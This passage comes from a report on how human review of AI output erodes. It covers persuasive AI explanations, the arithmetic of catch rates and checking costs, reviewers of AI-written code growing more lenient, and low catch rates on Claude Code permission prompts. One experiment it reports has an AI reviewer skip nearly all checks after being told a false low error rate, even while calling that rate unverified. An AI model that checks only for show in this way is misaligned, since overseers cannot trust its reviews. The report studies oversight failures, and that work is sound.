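A natural response is to make the AI give its reasons. If the draft refusal explained how the AI had calculated the cleaner's income, the caseworker might see that it had treated March as an ordinary month. This works when the explanation contains the faulty step and the caseworker knows enough to recognise it.

An explanation can also make a wrong answer easier to accept. The reviewer is looking for a reason to approve or reject the draft, and a sensible explanation gives her one. She may then check whether the explanation makes sense, which is quicker than checking whether it fits the file. People tend to overestimate how well they understand something after reading a coherent account of it.

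The more often wrong answers come with convincing explanations, the less such an explanation should reassure a reviewer. Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 decisions, of which 900 are right. If 95% of the right drafts and 80% of the wrong ones have a convincing explanation, then 855 right drafts and 80 wrong ones will convince her. She should be 91% sure of a draft that convinces her, compared with 90% before she read the explanation. If she feels much surer than that, her extra confidence comes from how well the explanation is written. Language models write fluently about wrong answers too, so the two percentages may often be close. The idea that this fluency makes automation bias more likely is still a conjecture, and *Augmentation or erosion* found no study that had tested it directly.

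Researchers from Harvard Business School, the University of Washington and MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures, tested AI explanations with people reviewing real applications. In *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 entries to a global health competition should go to the next round. They worked without AI, with only a recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with its recommendation and a written rationale.

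Rationales made little difference when GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry on factual grounds. On matters of opinion, the screeners followed its recommendations 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. Experts and non-experts responded similarly. This fits the idea that people rely on an explanation most when they have no fact to check it against.

The extra agreement did not produce better decisions. In a later paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), the same team reported that both AI groups outperformed people working alone, but that adding rationales did not improve decisions further. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the newest version of the paper reports that bare recommendations improved decisions, while recommendations with rationales did not. People who read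 the rationales were particularly likely to follow advice to reject entries, including entries that a panel of experts would have advanced.

The two later versions differ on whether explained advice is better than no advice, but both find that the explanation increased agreement with the AI without improving quality. "Quality" here means matching a few experts' judgments, and nobody knows yet which ventures will succeed. The 2025 work also found that screeners who clicked around more in the AI's factual reasons for rejection overrode the AI more often, especially when they had a rationale to read. So an explanation may help someone who uses it as a list of things to check.

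Other studies found more benefit in explanations. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes physicians who used an AI's explanation to test their own thinking, while laypeople were more likely to adopt the explanation as their own. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, reports that explanations did not significantly raise physicians' accuracy but made their confidence better match whether they were right. This is useful because a doctor who recognizes that she may be wrong can order another test or ask a colleague.

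Even these physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming a view, especially when it came with an explanation. This conflicts with the heart-sound trial, in which judging first gave no protection. The heart-sound AI gave only a one-word answer, so the order may matter more when the AI explains its answer, but nobody seems to have tested that directly.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which systematically biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy from 73% to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 63.9%, a gain that could be due to chance. The explanations highlighted parts of the image rather than giving reasons in words, so they may have been less persuasive than a language model's rationale, but they apparently didn't help clinicians much in spotting the bias either.

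### Rejecting correct advice

People also reject advice that is right, which wastes much of what a good AI could contribute. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people who had seen a statistical model make some mistaken forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. They seemed to judge the model's errors more harshly than a person's.

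Resistance can also come from habit. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists looked for a dangerously narrowed heart valve on ultrasound scans, with and without AI. The one who most needed help missed many cases when working alone and did no better with the AI, which the researchers read as resistance to changing an established way of reporting. The other four worked faster with the AI, and their score for telling severe cases from the rest rose from 0.866 to 0.894, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers separated out the resistant reader only after seeing the results, so the figures for the other four probably overstate the AI's benefit somewhat.

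Reviewers sometimes reject a correct answer because they lack knowledge, rather than out of distrust. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, one table had a correct value that looked wrong to anyone who did not know that companies can calculate the emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. Only 21% of the workers judged it correctly. The same lack of knowledge led workers to miss most of the rule errors.

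In the heart-sound trial, participants both rejected correct AI answers and accepted wrong ones. In the first block, the AI was right on nine recordings out of ten, while the AI-assisted participants were right on about 8.1. On average, they therefore rejected about 0.9 correct answers each if they all missed the AI's one error, and about 1.9 if they all caught it. In the last block, the same people accepted about four wrong answers out of ten. Telling them to trust the AI less would have helped in the last block but hurt in the first, where following it every time would have made them right on 90% of recordings.

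## Why checking less can look reasonable: the arithmetic of review

In the heart-sound trial, trusting the AI less would have helped the physicians while it was failing but hurt them while it was working. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer catches, how much effort checking takes, and how much harm missed errors do. If we put numbers on these, we can calculate when a sensible person would check less and when doing so causes damage.

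### How many errors escape

An AI error takes effect only if the AI makes it and the reviewer misses it, so:

*escaped errors = cases × AI error rate × (1 − catch rate)*

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) bases its model of paid reviewers on the same relation. Below, we apply the relation to two invented offices that each handle 1,000 cases, assuming for now that reviewers never change a correct answer to a wrong one.

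| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | 10% | 4% |
| AI errors | 100 | 40 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 15% |
| Errors caught | 70 | 6 |
| Escaped errors | 30 | 34 |
| Approval rate | 93% | 99.4% |
| Approval rate if review were perfect | 90% | 96% |

The second office sends out more wrong decisions even though its AI is much better. A catch rate of 25% would have been enough to match the first office. The next section covers how reviewers change over time, including whether real catch rates fall this far.

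The number of cases matters too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI helps companies submit three times as many, and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives a more optimistic calculation. A researcher who spots 80% of the hazards in a laboratory works with an AI that spots 60%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a hazard 8% of the time (20% × 40%). With an AI that spots 70%, the figure falls to 6%. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the researcher still spots 80% as the AI improves. That is plausible if she searches the laboratory herself before seeing the AI's list, but much less so for a reviewer who reads a finished draft.

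### What an approval rate can and cannot tell a manager

The second office approves 99.4% of its drafts, while a perfect reviewer would have approved 96%. But the manager can make that comparison only if somebody has measured the AI's error rate. Even an approval rate of exactly 96% would not show that the office had overridden the drafts that contained errors.

With both numbers, the manager can work out that the catch rate is at most 15%, because six overrides can have caught no more than six of the 40 errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* applies the same reasoning to a person who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero, and concludes that this person is not reviewing.

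Someone has to examine the reviews themselves to find the catch rate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls for assessing the quality of a sample of reviews, along with the rejection rate and the time each approval took. If the approvals turn out to be a formality, the paper classes the AI agent as more autonomous than the firm's policy states.

### When a check pays

A check costs something every time, but it helps only when the AI is wrong and the reviewer notices. It pays when:

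*AI error rate × chance of detection × loss avoided > cost of the check*

Suppose a wrong decision costs the benefits office 500 euros, a check costs 10 euros in staff time, and a caseworker who checks a wrong draft finds the error 70% of the time. If 4% of drafts are wrong, a check saves 14 euros on average (0.04 × 0.7 × 500), so the office should make it. If 1% are wrong, a check saves 3.50 euros on average, so the office loses money by checking. The break-even error rate is about 2.9%.

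Manufacturers have used this kind of rule for decades. In 1986, the quality engineer W. Edwards Deming proposed a threshold defect rate equal to the cost of inspecting one piece divided by the cost of accepting a defective one (Baudin, 2017). Under his rule, a factory inspects every piece if its defect rate is above the threshold and none if it is below. With our numbers the threshold is 2%, which is lower than 2.9% because Deming's formula assumes inspectors find every defect.

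Under an all-or-nothing rule, a more accurate AI can lead to more wrong decisions. At an error rate of 3%, checking barely saves money, and reviewers miss nine of the 30 errors in 1,000 cases. If the rate falls to 2.8%, checking no longer saves money, so the office stops and all 28 errors go uncorrected. The office now makes about three times as many wrong decisions, yet by its own accounts it is slightly better off. It spends 14,000 euros on errors, compared with 14,500 before, when it spent 10,000 on checks and 4,500 on missed errors. Stopping is reasonable only if 500 euros is a fair estimate of what each error costs. If that figure covers the appeal and the back payment but not what happens to a claimant who misses her rent, the office has stopped checking too early.

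In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper on recruitment, Dell'Acqua proved a related result, that a more precise machine can lead to worse decisions. The recruiter in the model can either investigate a candidate, which takes effort but always gives the right answer, or follow the machine. She investigates only when the machine's signal leaves her unsure. She is always right when the machine is useless, because she always investigates, and when it is perfect, because she can follow it. In between she makes mistakes, so over some range her decisions get worse as the machine becomes more precise.

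In Qi and Wang's model (*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, 2026), better AI always improves the joint result if people judge its ability accurately. It can make the result worse only if they overrate the AI. The two models seem to disagree mainly because they count different things. Dell'Acqua's measures the accuracy of each decision, whereas in Qi and Wang's, workers spend the effort they save on additional projects, and that output counts in their favour.

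All of this assumes that the person deciding whether to check bears the whole loss. Our caseworker might bear a fifth of it, through complaints, rework and an awkward talk with her manager. An error that gets through then costs her 100 euros, so at a 4% error rate a check is worth 2.80 euros to her. If it takes 10 euros' worth of effort, she stops. Checking would be worth her while only if the AI were wrong more than 14% of the time. At error rates between 2.9% and 14%, checking is worthwhile for the office but not for her.

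*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict in general form. A worker decides whether to hand a task to the AI and how hard to verify the output, weighing the effort and losses that fall on her rather than on the institution. At certain points, a tiny difference in her ability to verify moves her from careful checking to none, even though the model includes no bias or misplaced trust. A manager who sees checking collapse and orders training against complacency may therefore be treating the wrong problem. However, real caseworkers also have professional standards, and few of them make this calculation.

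The burden of checking a draft also varies. In the *Queue & AI* (2026) model, it rises when cases pile up behind the reviewer, so she becomes more selective and leaves more drafts unreviewed. A later section covers workload and workplace incentives.

The office could try to encourage checking by paying the caseworker a bonus for every correct decision. At a 4% error rate, checking raises the chance of a correct decision by only 2.8 percentage points, so if the effort of checking is equivalent to a 10-euro cost for her, the bonus has to be at least 357 euros to make checking worthwhile. She would collect it on nearly every case, including all those in which the AI was right anyway. At a 1% error rate, the bonus has to be at least 1,429 euros.

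Yin and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If the bonus is a fixed sum per correct answer, the expected payment must grow at least in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes might slow the growth, but as long as pay depends only on accuracy, the cost rises without limit as errors become rarer. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School had earlier called this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational manager might accept the AI's occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Yin and colleagues propose paying for catching seeded errors, since the employer decides how common those are.

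### When overrides do harm

In practice the reviewer also changes some answers that were right, which we have ignored so far. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and she catches 28 of them, a respectable 70%. If she also wrongly changes 3% of the 960 correct drafts, she creates about 29 new errors. Together with the 12 she missed, the office sends out about 41 wrong decisions, compared with 40 if she had not reviewed the drafts.

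To do any good here, she has to keep her mistaken overrides below 2.9% of the correct drafts. The limit gets tighter as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil. With an AI that is wrong 1% of the time and the same catch rate, it is 0.7%. (The sums treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they may not be.)

Dell'Acqua also ran an experiment that people often cite as evidence that good AI makes workers lazy. In it, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 job applications and predicted from the CVs whether each candidate's mathematical ability was above a threshold. Some had an AI that was right 75% of the time, others had one that was right 85% of the time, and they were told which. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort on the task, and the paper reports that they were less accurate.

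Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, reads the raw figures as showing that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The one-point gap between the two AI groups is small. It became statistically significant, barely, only on a score that also counted how confident the recruiters were, and Collins doubts that it would replicate. Recruiters with the weaker AI did about as well as it would have done alone. Those with the better AI were right only 74% of the time, when it would have been right 85% of the time alone, so even if they were paying less attention, they still overrode it far too often.

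Human review can make an accurate AI's judgments worse, partly because reviewers are overconfident. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 people judge whether written statements were true, with predictions from a fictitious AI. When the AI was 89% accurate, participants' changes made its judgments less accurate. They departed from its predictions more often when it was more confident, especially when it called a statement a lie. Laypeople detect lies at about chance level, but the participants tended to overestimate their ability. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people give AI predictions too little weight, more because they overrate their own information than because they underrate the AI.

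Pride can also lead people to reject good advice. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which concern about their image made participants follow the AI less. They replaced advice they knew to be 85% accurate with their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time.

Some reviewers do improve on the machine. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. Those judges may have been better at picking out what mattered in the information the algorithm didn't have.

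### A model of how long to check

Under Deming's rule, a person either does a check or skips it, but the caseworker can also skim. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, October 2026) models how long a reviewer should look. The title refers to Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who tried shaving with two razors at once. He saved 44 seconds but then lost two minutes bandaging his throat.

In the model, each extra minute of looking makes it more likely that the reviewer finds an error, but by less than the minute before. In Lijo's main example, an error that is there takes five minutes to find on average. Fixing it takes ten minutes, and an escaped error costs somebody 600 minutes later on. The break-even error rate is then 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85%. If the AI is wrong less often than that, the reviewer should not check at all. If it is wrong more often, the best checking time is:

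*minutes of checking = 5 × ln(AI error rate ÷ 0.85%)*

The table works this out for four error rates, assuming that the reviewer knows the true one.

| AI error rate | Minutes of checking per draft | Catch rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 8.5 |
| 4% | 7.8 | 79% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 5 |

Until the AI passes the break-even point, improving it saves time but doesn't change the number of errors that get past review. The reviewer's catch rate falls from 92% to 15% even though she makes the best possible decision at every step, so a low catch rate alone doesn't prove that she is careless.

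The reviewer loses time overall when she overrates the AI. If it is wrong 10% of the time and she believes the rate is 1%, she spends 0.8 minutes on each draft instead of 12.3, and 85 errors per 1,000 drafts escape instead of 8.5. She appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, but dealing with the extra errors turns that into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Underrating the AI by the same factor wastes only about seven minutes. A reviewer who can't find out the true error rate should therefore lean towards distrust, at least when escaped errors take this long to deal with.

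The exact numbers depend on the model's simplifying assumptions, such as one error per draft and no mistaken overrides. When Lijo changed how the chance of detection grows with time, escaped errors no longer stayed flat. But overrating an AI made work faster and worse in every variation of the model.

Lijo then tested parts of the model in an experiment that used language models as reviewers instead of people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs that another Claude model had drafted from company filings. Each brief contained nine figures, and Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures would save time on average if more than 4.5% of the briefs were wrong.

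When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it checked either nothing or everything. At an error rate of 2% it usually checked nothing, and from 10% upwards it always checked every line. This pattern is closer to Deming's rule than to Lijo's formula.

Lijo also told the reviewer model that 3% of the briefs were wrong when the true figure was 30%. The model then made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. When given the true rate, it made at least one lookup in every review and no wrong figure got through. It corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so wrong figures got through only when it hadn't looked up the lines that would have exposed them. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the model noted that the figure was unverified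 and then checked nothing.

The experiment provides little evidence about the caseworker. The reviewer was a single model that doesn't get tired or bored, and its instructions specified its costs. Nine lookups were also enough to check the whole brief, so a complete check missed nothing. The experiment therefore could not test the prediction that the level of undetected errors stays constant. It is more directly relevant to organisations that use one AI to check another, because a wrong figure for the first AI's reliability can make the second stop checking almost entirely.

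### How many clean audits are enough

If checking doesn't pay below some error rate, an organisation needs to know whether its AI is below it. Statisticians have a simple rule for this. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons: if a complication has not occurred in *n* operations, the highest rate compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by *n*. Turned round, it gives the number of audits an office needs:

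*clean audits needed ≈ 3 ÷ tolerable error rate*

If the tolerable error rate is 1%, it takes 300 audits without an error to be about 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below that. If the AI were wrong in 1% of cases, the chance of 300 correct drafts in a row would be 0.99^300, or just under 5%. The benefits office, whose break-even rate is 2.9%, would need about 105 audits without an error, and a tolerable rate of 0.1% would require 3,000.

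Even an AI that is wrong in 0.5% of cases, half the tolerable rate, has only a 22% chance of passing the test of 300 audits without an error. After one error, the AI's error rate may still be below 1%, but the office then needs about 475 audits in total, with no second error, to be as confident of that.

The rule also assumes that auditors find every error. If they notice only 70% of errors, the office needs about 430 clean audits instead of 300. Ordinary approvals in the log can't replace these audits one for one, because reviewers may catch far fewer errors. At a catch rate of 15%, it would take 2,000 approvals without an override to provide the same evidence as 300 audits that catch every error, and if the reviewer reads nothing, no number of approvals is enough.

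The cases have to be independent and typical of what the AI will handle later. If the AI misreads arrears and employers mostly pay them in March, 300 clean files from June won't reveal the problem. The model that drafted Lijo's briefs made no errors of its own in 140 of them, but the briefs came from only 20 sets of filings, so they count for less than 140 independent audits, as Lijo acknowledges. If they had been independent, they would put the model's error rate below about 2.1%, well under the 4.5% at which checking became worthwhile, and the review would have been unnecessary.

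Finally, the system has to stay the same. An update to the AI, a change in the benefit rules or a new kind of claimant can make the old audits worthless, and once review has stopped, nobody is looking at the drafts. Deming's rule has the same weakness. In a 1985 article on its use in factories, Papadakis points out that the rule assumes the process is continuously monitored and that no batches come from periods when it was out of control. Deming hoped that manufacturers would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting everything. In several of the cases Papadakis analysed, manufacturers had tried for a long time to do so and still had to inspect every piece.

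## The third stage: how review turns into approval with experience

A caseworker who now spends two minutes on a draft may have spent ten a year ago and six in the spring, and no record shows when she stopped opening the payslips. To detect such a change, researchers have to follow the same people over time. Software development is a good field for such studies because public code-sharing sites keep a dated record of every review.

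### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

Programmers propose changes to shared software by submitting a pull request, which someone else reviews. The reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or only leave comments. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. The data cover 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025, with a median of 17 per person. The researchers compared each person's early reviews with their late ones.

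| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments fell by 22%. Comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% stayed the same.

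These people had not reached the approval stage. Even in the last tenth, more than half of their reviews ended without an approval. A reviewer can comment first and approve later, so a larger share of pull requests was probably approved eventually. The study is evidence of a drift towards approval over a few months, but not of where the drift ends.

General leniency does not explain the rise in approvals of AI-written code, because approvals of human-written code fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects, and 728 people reviewed both kinds. In January, reviewers approved AI-written code less often than human-written code, at 30.7% compared with 37.8%. By June, the approval rate for AI-written code had risen to about ten points above the rate for human-written code, which had fallen to 29.1%.

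*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up using the same reviewers, describes the trend for human-written code as flat rather than falling. The argument holds either way, since it only requires that approvals of human-written code did not rise. A more serious problem is that the comparison is between monthly totals. Only 26 people had reviewed enough AI-written code in both periods to compare each person's earlier and later reviews.

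The work may also have changed. If programmers gave a growing share of their easy changes to the agents, the AI-written pull requests would have become easier to approve and the human-written ones harder, even if reviewers kept the same standards. Yu and colleagues found that the AI-written pull requests did not get shorter, but length does not reliably show how difficult a change is.

They also tried to separate a reviewer's experience from the passage of time, and found that approval was associated with the number of reviews she had done rather than the date. This is hard to establish when most people contributed so few reviews, because each person's experience increases over time.

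### Trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals. The first is calibrated trust, in which reviewers relied more on the agents because that reliance was warranted. The second is workload, in which reviewers let more pull requests through as they piled up. The third is habituation, in which a response weakens with repetition.

| Explanation | Why approvals rise | Bad code among the approvals | What should restore careful review |
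|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated trust | The code has improved, or reviewers have learned that it was better than they feared | Stays low | Signs that the code has got worse |
| Workload | The queue has grown | Rises when the queue is long | A shorter queue |
| Habituation | Reviewers have seen many similar requests | Rises with the number of requests already seen | A break, or a request that looks different |

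Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation for the rise in approvals, with workload adding to it. They argue that reviewers with calibrated trust would approve more but inspect the code as closely as before, whereas these reviewers commented less. People whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment fewer per review, while those whose rate was stable commented about as much as before.

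This argument is weaker than it looks because all three explanations predict fewer comments. The number of comments depends on both the number of faults and how hard the reviewer looks, so better code would also get fewer comments. Calibrated trust can also lead to less inspection, since in Lijo's model of how long to check, a reviewer who correctly learns that the AI makes fewer errors should spend less time on each draft.

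The evidence on workload is mixed. The median time from the submission of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in people's early reviews to 13.5 hours in their late ones. Most of that time was presumably spent waiting, which fits a growing backlog. But pull requests that had waited longer were hardly more likely to be approved, and the slight difference could be due to chance.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* tested another sign of habituation. If reviewers were gradually ceasing to read the code, their comments should have become vaguer. The study measured variety of vocabulary, references to specific pieces of code and requests for action in 10,104 comments, and found no decline in any of them. The average comment was 17.6 words long at the start and 17.5 at the end. People commented less often, but their comments were as specific as before. Reviewers seem more likely to have approved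 some pull requests with little reading and read others carefully than to have become less attentive to all of them equally. Whether that was sensible or careless depends on what was in the ones they did not read carefully.

Some evidence counted against one form of calibrated trust, in which a single agent improves and its reviewers notice. Among people who reviewed code from several agents, approval rates for Copilot, Devin and Codex all rose by about nine or ten percentage points. But the samples were small, and the makers of all three agents were updating them that year, so the agents could have improved together.

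We can't choose between the explanations from the approval log alone, because we would also need to know how good the code was. Suppose a reviewer gets 100 pull requests early on, of which 28 are sound, and she approves exactly those. Later she gets another 100 and approves 42. If the agents have improved and 42 are now sound, she may still be making no mistakes. If only 28 are sound, at least 14 of her approvals are wrong, and she catches at most 58 of the 72 unsound pull requests, or 81%, when she used to catch them all.

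Records of bugs found after the code went into use would help to tell these cases apart, but the dataset has none, as both papers acknowledge. They show fairly convincingly that approvals rose, but not that oversight got worse. The three explanations can also all apply to one person at once. A reviewer might have good reasons to trust the agent, have 30 requests waiting, and no longer notice what the last ones contain.

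### One dangerous command per tester

Measuring a catch rate directly requires planted errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports such a test of Claude Code, an agent that can ask the user to approve or refuse a command before running it. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester clicked.

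Only 143 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. A classifier that screens each command before it runs blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only six that it would have allowed.

The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. The 15% catch rate in the earlier arithmetic was invented, but people can evidently perform that badly, at least when clicking through permission prompts.

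Habituation within the session can explain only a small part of this, because testers missed about five dangerous commands out of six even early on. Some may have brought the habit from their own work, since Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts (though they reject far more of the longer plans it presents). Others may not have understood the command or cared what happened to a test environment.

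The drop from 17% to 5% could also have a cause other than habituation. Each tester saw one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group, or whether it randomized when the command appeared. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, the late group would contain more careless people even if nobody's attention had declined.

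Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, and it published the experiment in an announcement that the automatic check would replace manual approval as the default for many customers. The product is more attractive if the agent stops less often, because it can then do more work. In the announcement, Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands in this experiment. That rate matters because a check that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones.

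The testers were also not working on their own projects. A developer who would lose a week's work might read a deletion command more carefully than someone paid to complete a session. On the other hand, the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of what developers catch at work, but a gap of 75 points is too wide for these weaknesses alone to explain.

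### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic has also studied how often people using Claude Code on their own work let it act without asking for approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. By August, the company reported that 62% of users had at some point switched off approval prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can change or delete almost anything on a computer.

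These figures do not necessarily show the last step of the erosion, in which people drop even the nominal sign-off, because experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), while more experienced users did so in around 9%. Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience, from approving each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting.

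The behavior of the company's own staff provides some support for this. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People with calibrated trust should intervene less as an agent improves, although Claude itself judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

The rise in interruptions is harder to interpret, because part of it may reflect a change in how users stop the agent rather than more active supervision. A beginner who sees every action in advance can refuse permission, so she has less need to interrupt, while someone who has switched the prompts off can stop the agent only by interrupting. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users started with manual approval because it was the default.

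Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. In a sample of 500,000, they most often did so to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Sometimes the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step herself.

The most experienced users are also unusual. The auto-approval figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent probably didn't use it that much, so some of the difference between new and experienced users may come from who kept using it.

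Interviews better show how developers supervise agents by means other than approvals. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. A developer who has confined the agent to one folder has less reason to read every prompt about that folder, so measuring her oversight by her approvals would understate it.

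However, Dhanorkar and colleagues describe this oversight as "efficient, not perfect". Some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, but tests catch only the errors they cover. Moving from approvals to monitoring can improve oversight or make its gaps less obvious. Anthropic's usage data can't show which happened, because nobody knows how many errors users missed under either arrangement.

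The caseworker has fewer ways to supervise like this. A developer can run the code, see that it fails and usually restore the previous version. A wrong refusal letter gives no such sign of failure, so somebody has to work through the cleaner's payslips to find out whether her refusal is right. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own findings, saying that the shift towards monitoring may be slower or take a different form where checking an output takes the same expertise as producing it.

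### Noticing that one has stopped reading

People sometimes report that their attention has slipped. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests kept looking alike.

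Some respondents to the same survey adjusted their oversight more deliberately. 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 31.8% said they reduced their oversight after the agent had proved reliable. A person can therefore be habituated to routine requests and still have calibrated trust where the risk is greater, if they notice which requests are risky. In Anthropic's test, however, most testers approved the planted command even though it was clearly dangerous.

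Self-reports may also overstate how carefully people review. In the survey, 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions. That figure can't be compared directly with the numbers from Anthropic's testers, who were different people working under different conditions. Still, it would be unwise to rely on reviewers to report when they have stopped reviewing.

Salerno and colleagues warn that this is a problem for permission systems that use a person's past decisions to predict what she would allow in future. If she approved the last 40 requests without reading them, because of fatigue or a deadline, such a system would treat those approvals as her considered preference.

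Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it. Some had done so knowingly, and one called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others realized only afterwards. One said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly", and another noticed only when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

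Being active did not protect them. Several described sending the agent one instruction after another, or repeatedly asking it to fix something, while paying attention only to whether the result worked. This would have looked like supervision to an observer, and perhaps to them.

The researchers then watched 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these defects, or 39%. For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

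In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did at least some checking beyond what the task required, but much of that checking could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily have revealed this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should then be zero. People who ran tests that could not reveal the defect still felt that they had checked.

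Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more useful than their confidence. Sixteen people each caught one silent defect and missed another, and on average they rated their checking as more thorough for the one they caught. So people may be able to tell that they are checking less than usual, even if they can't tell that they have missed something.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the defective task came immediately after one in which the checks had failed. When a single correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the result is only suggestive. If it holds up, a caseworker who finds a bad draft may go back to skimming after just one good one.

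Experience did not always make people worse, though. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing which of their earlier solutions were wrong. One said this led them to suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Practice at the tasks may explain some of the improvement, but reviewers who never find out what they missed have little to learn from. The caseworker is closer to that position, since a wrong refusal leaves no sign if the claimant doesn't appeal.

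### Why repeated exposure needs its own experiments

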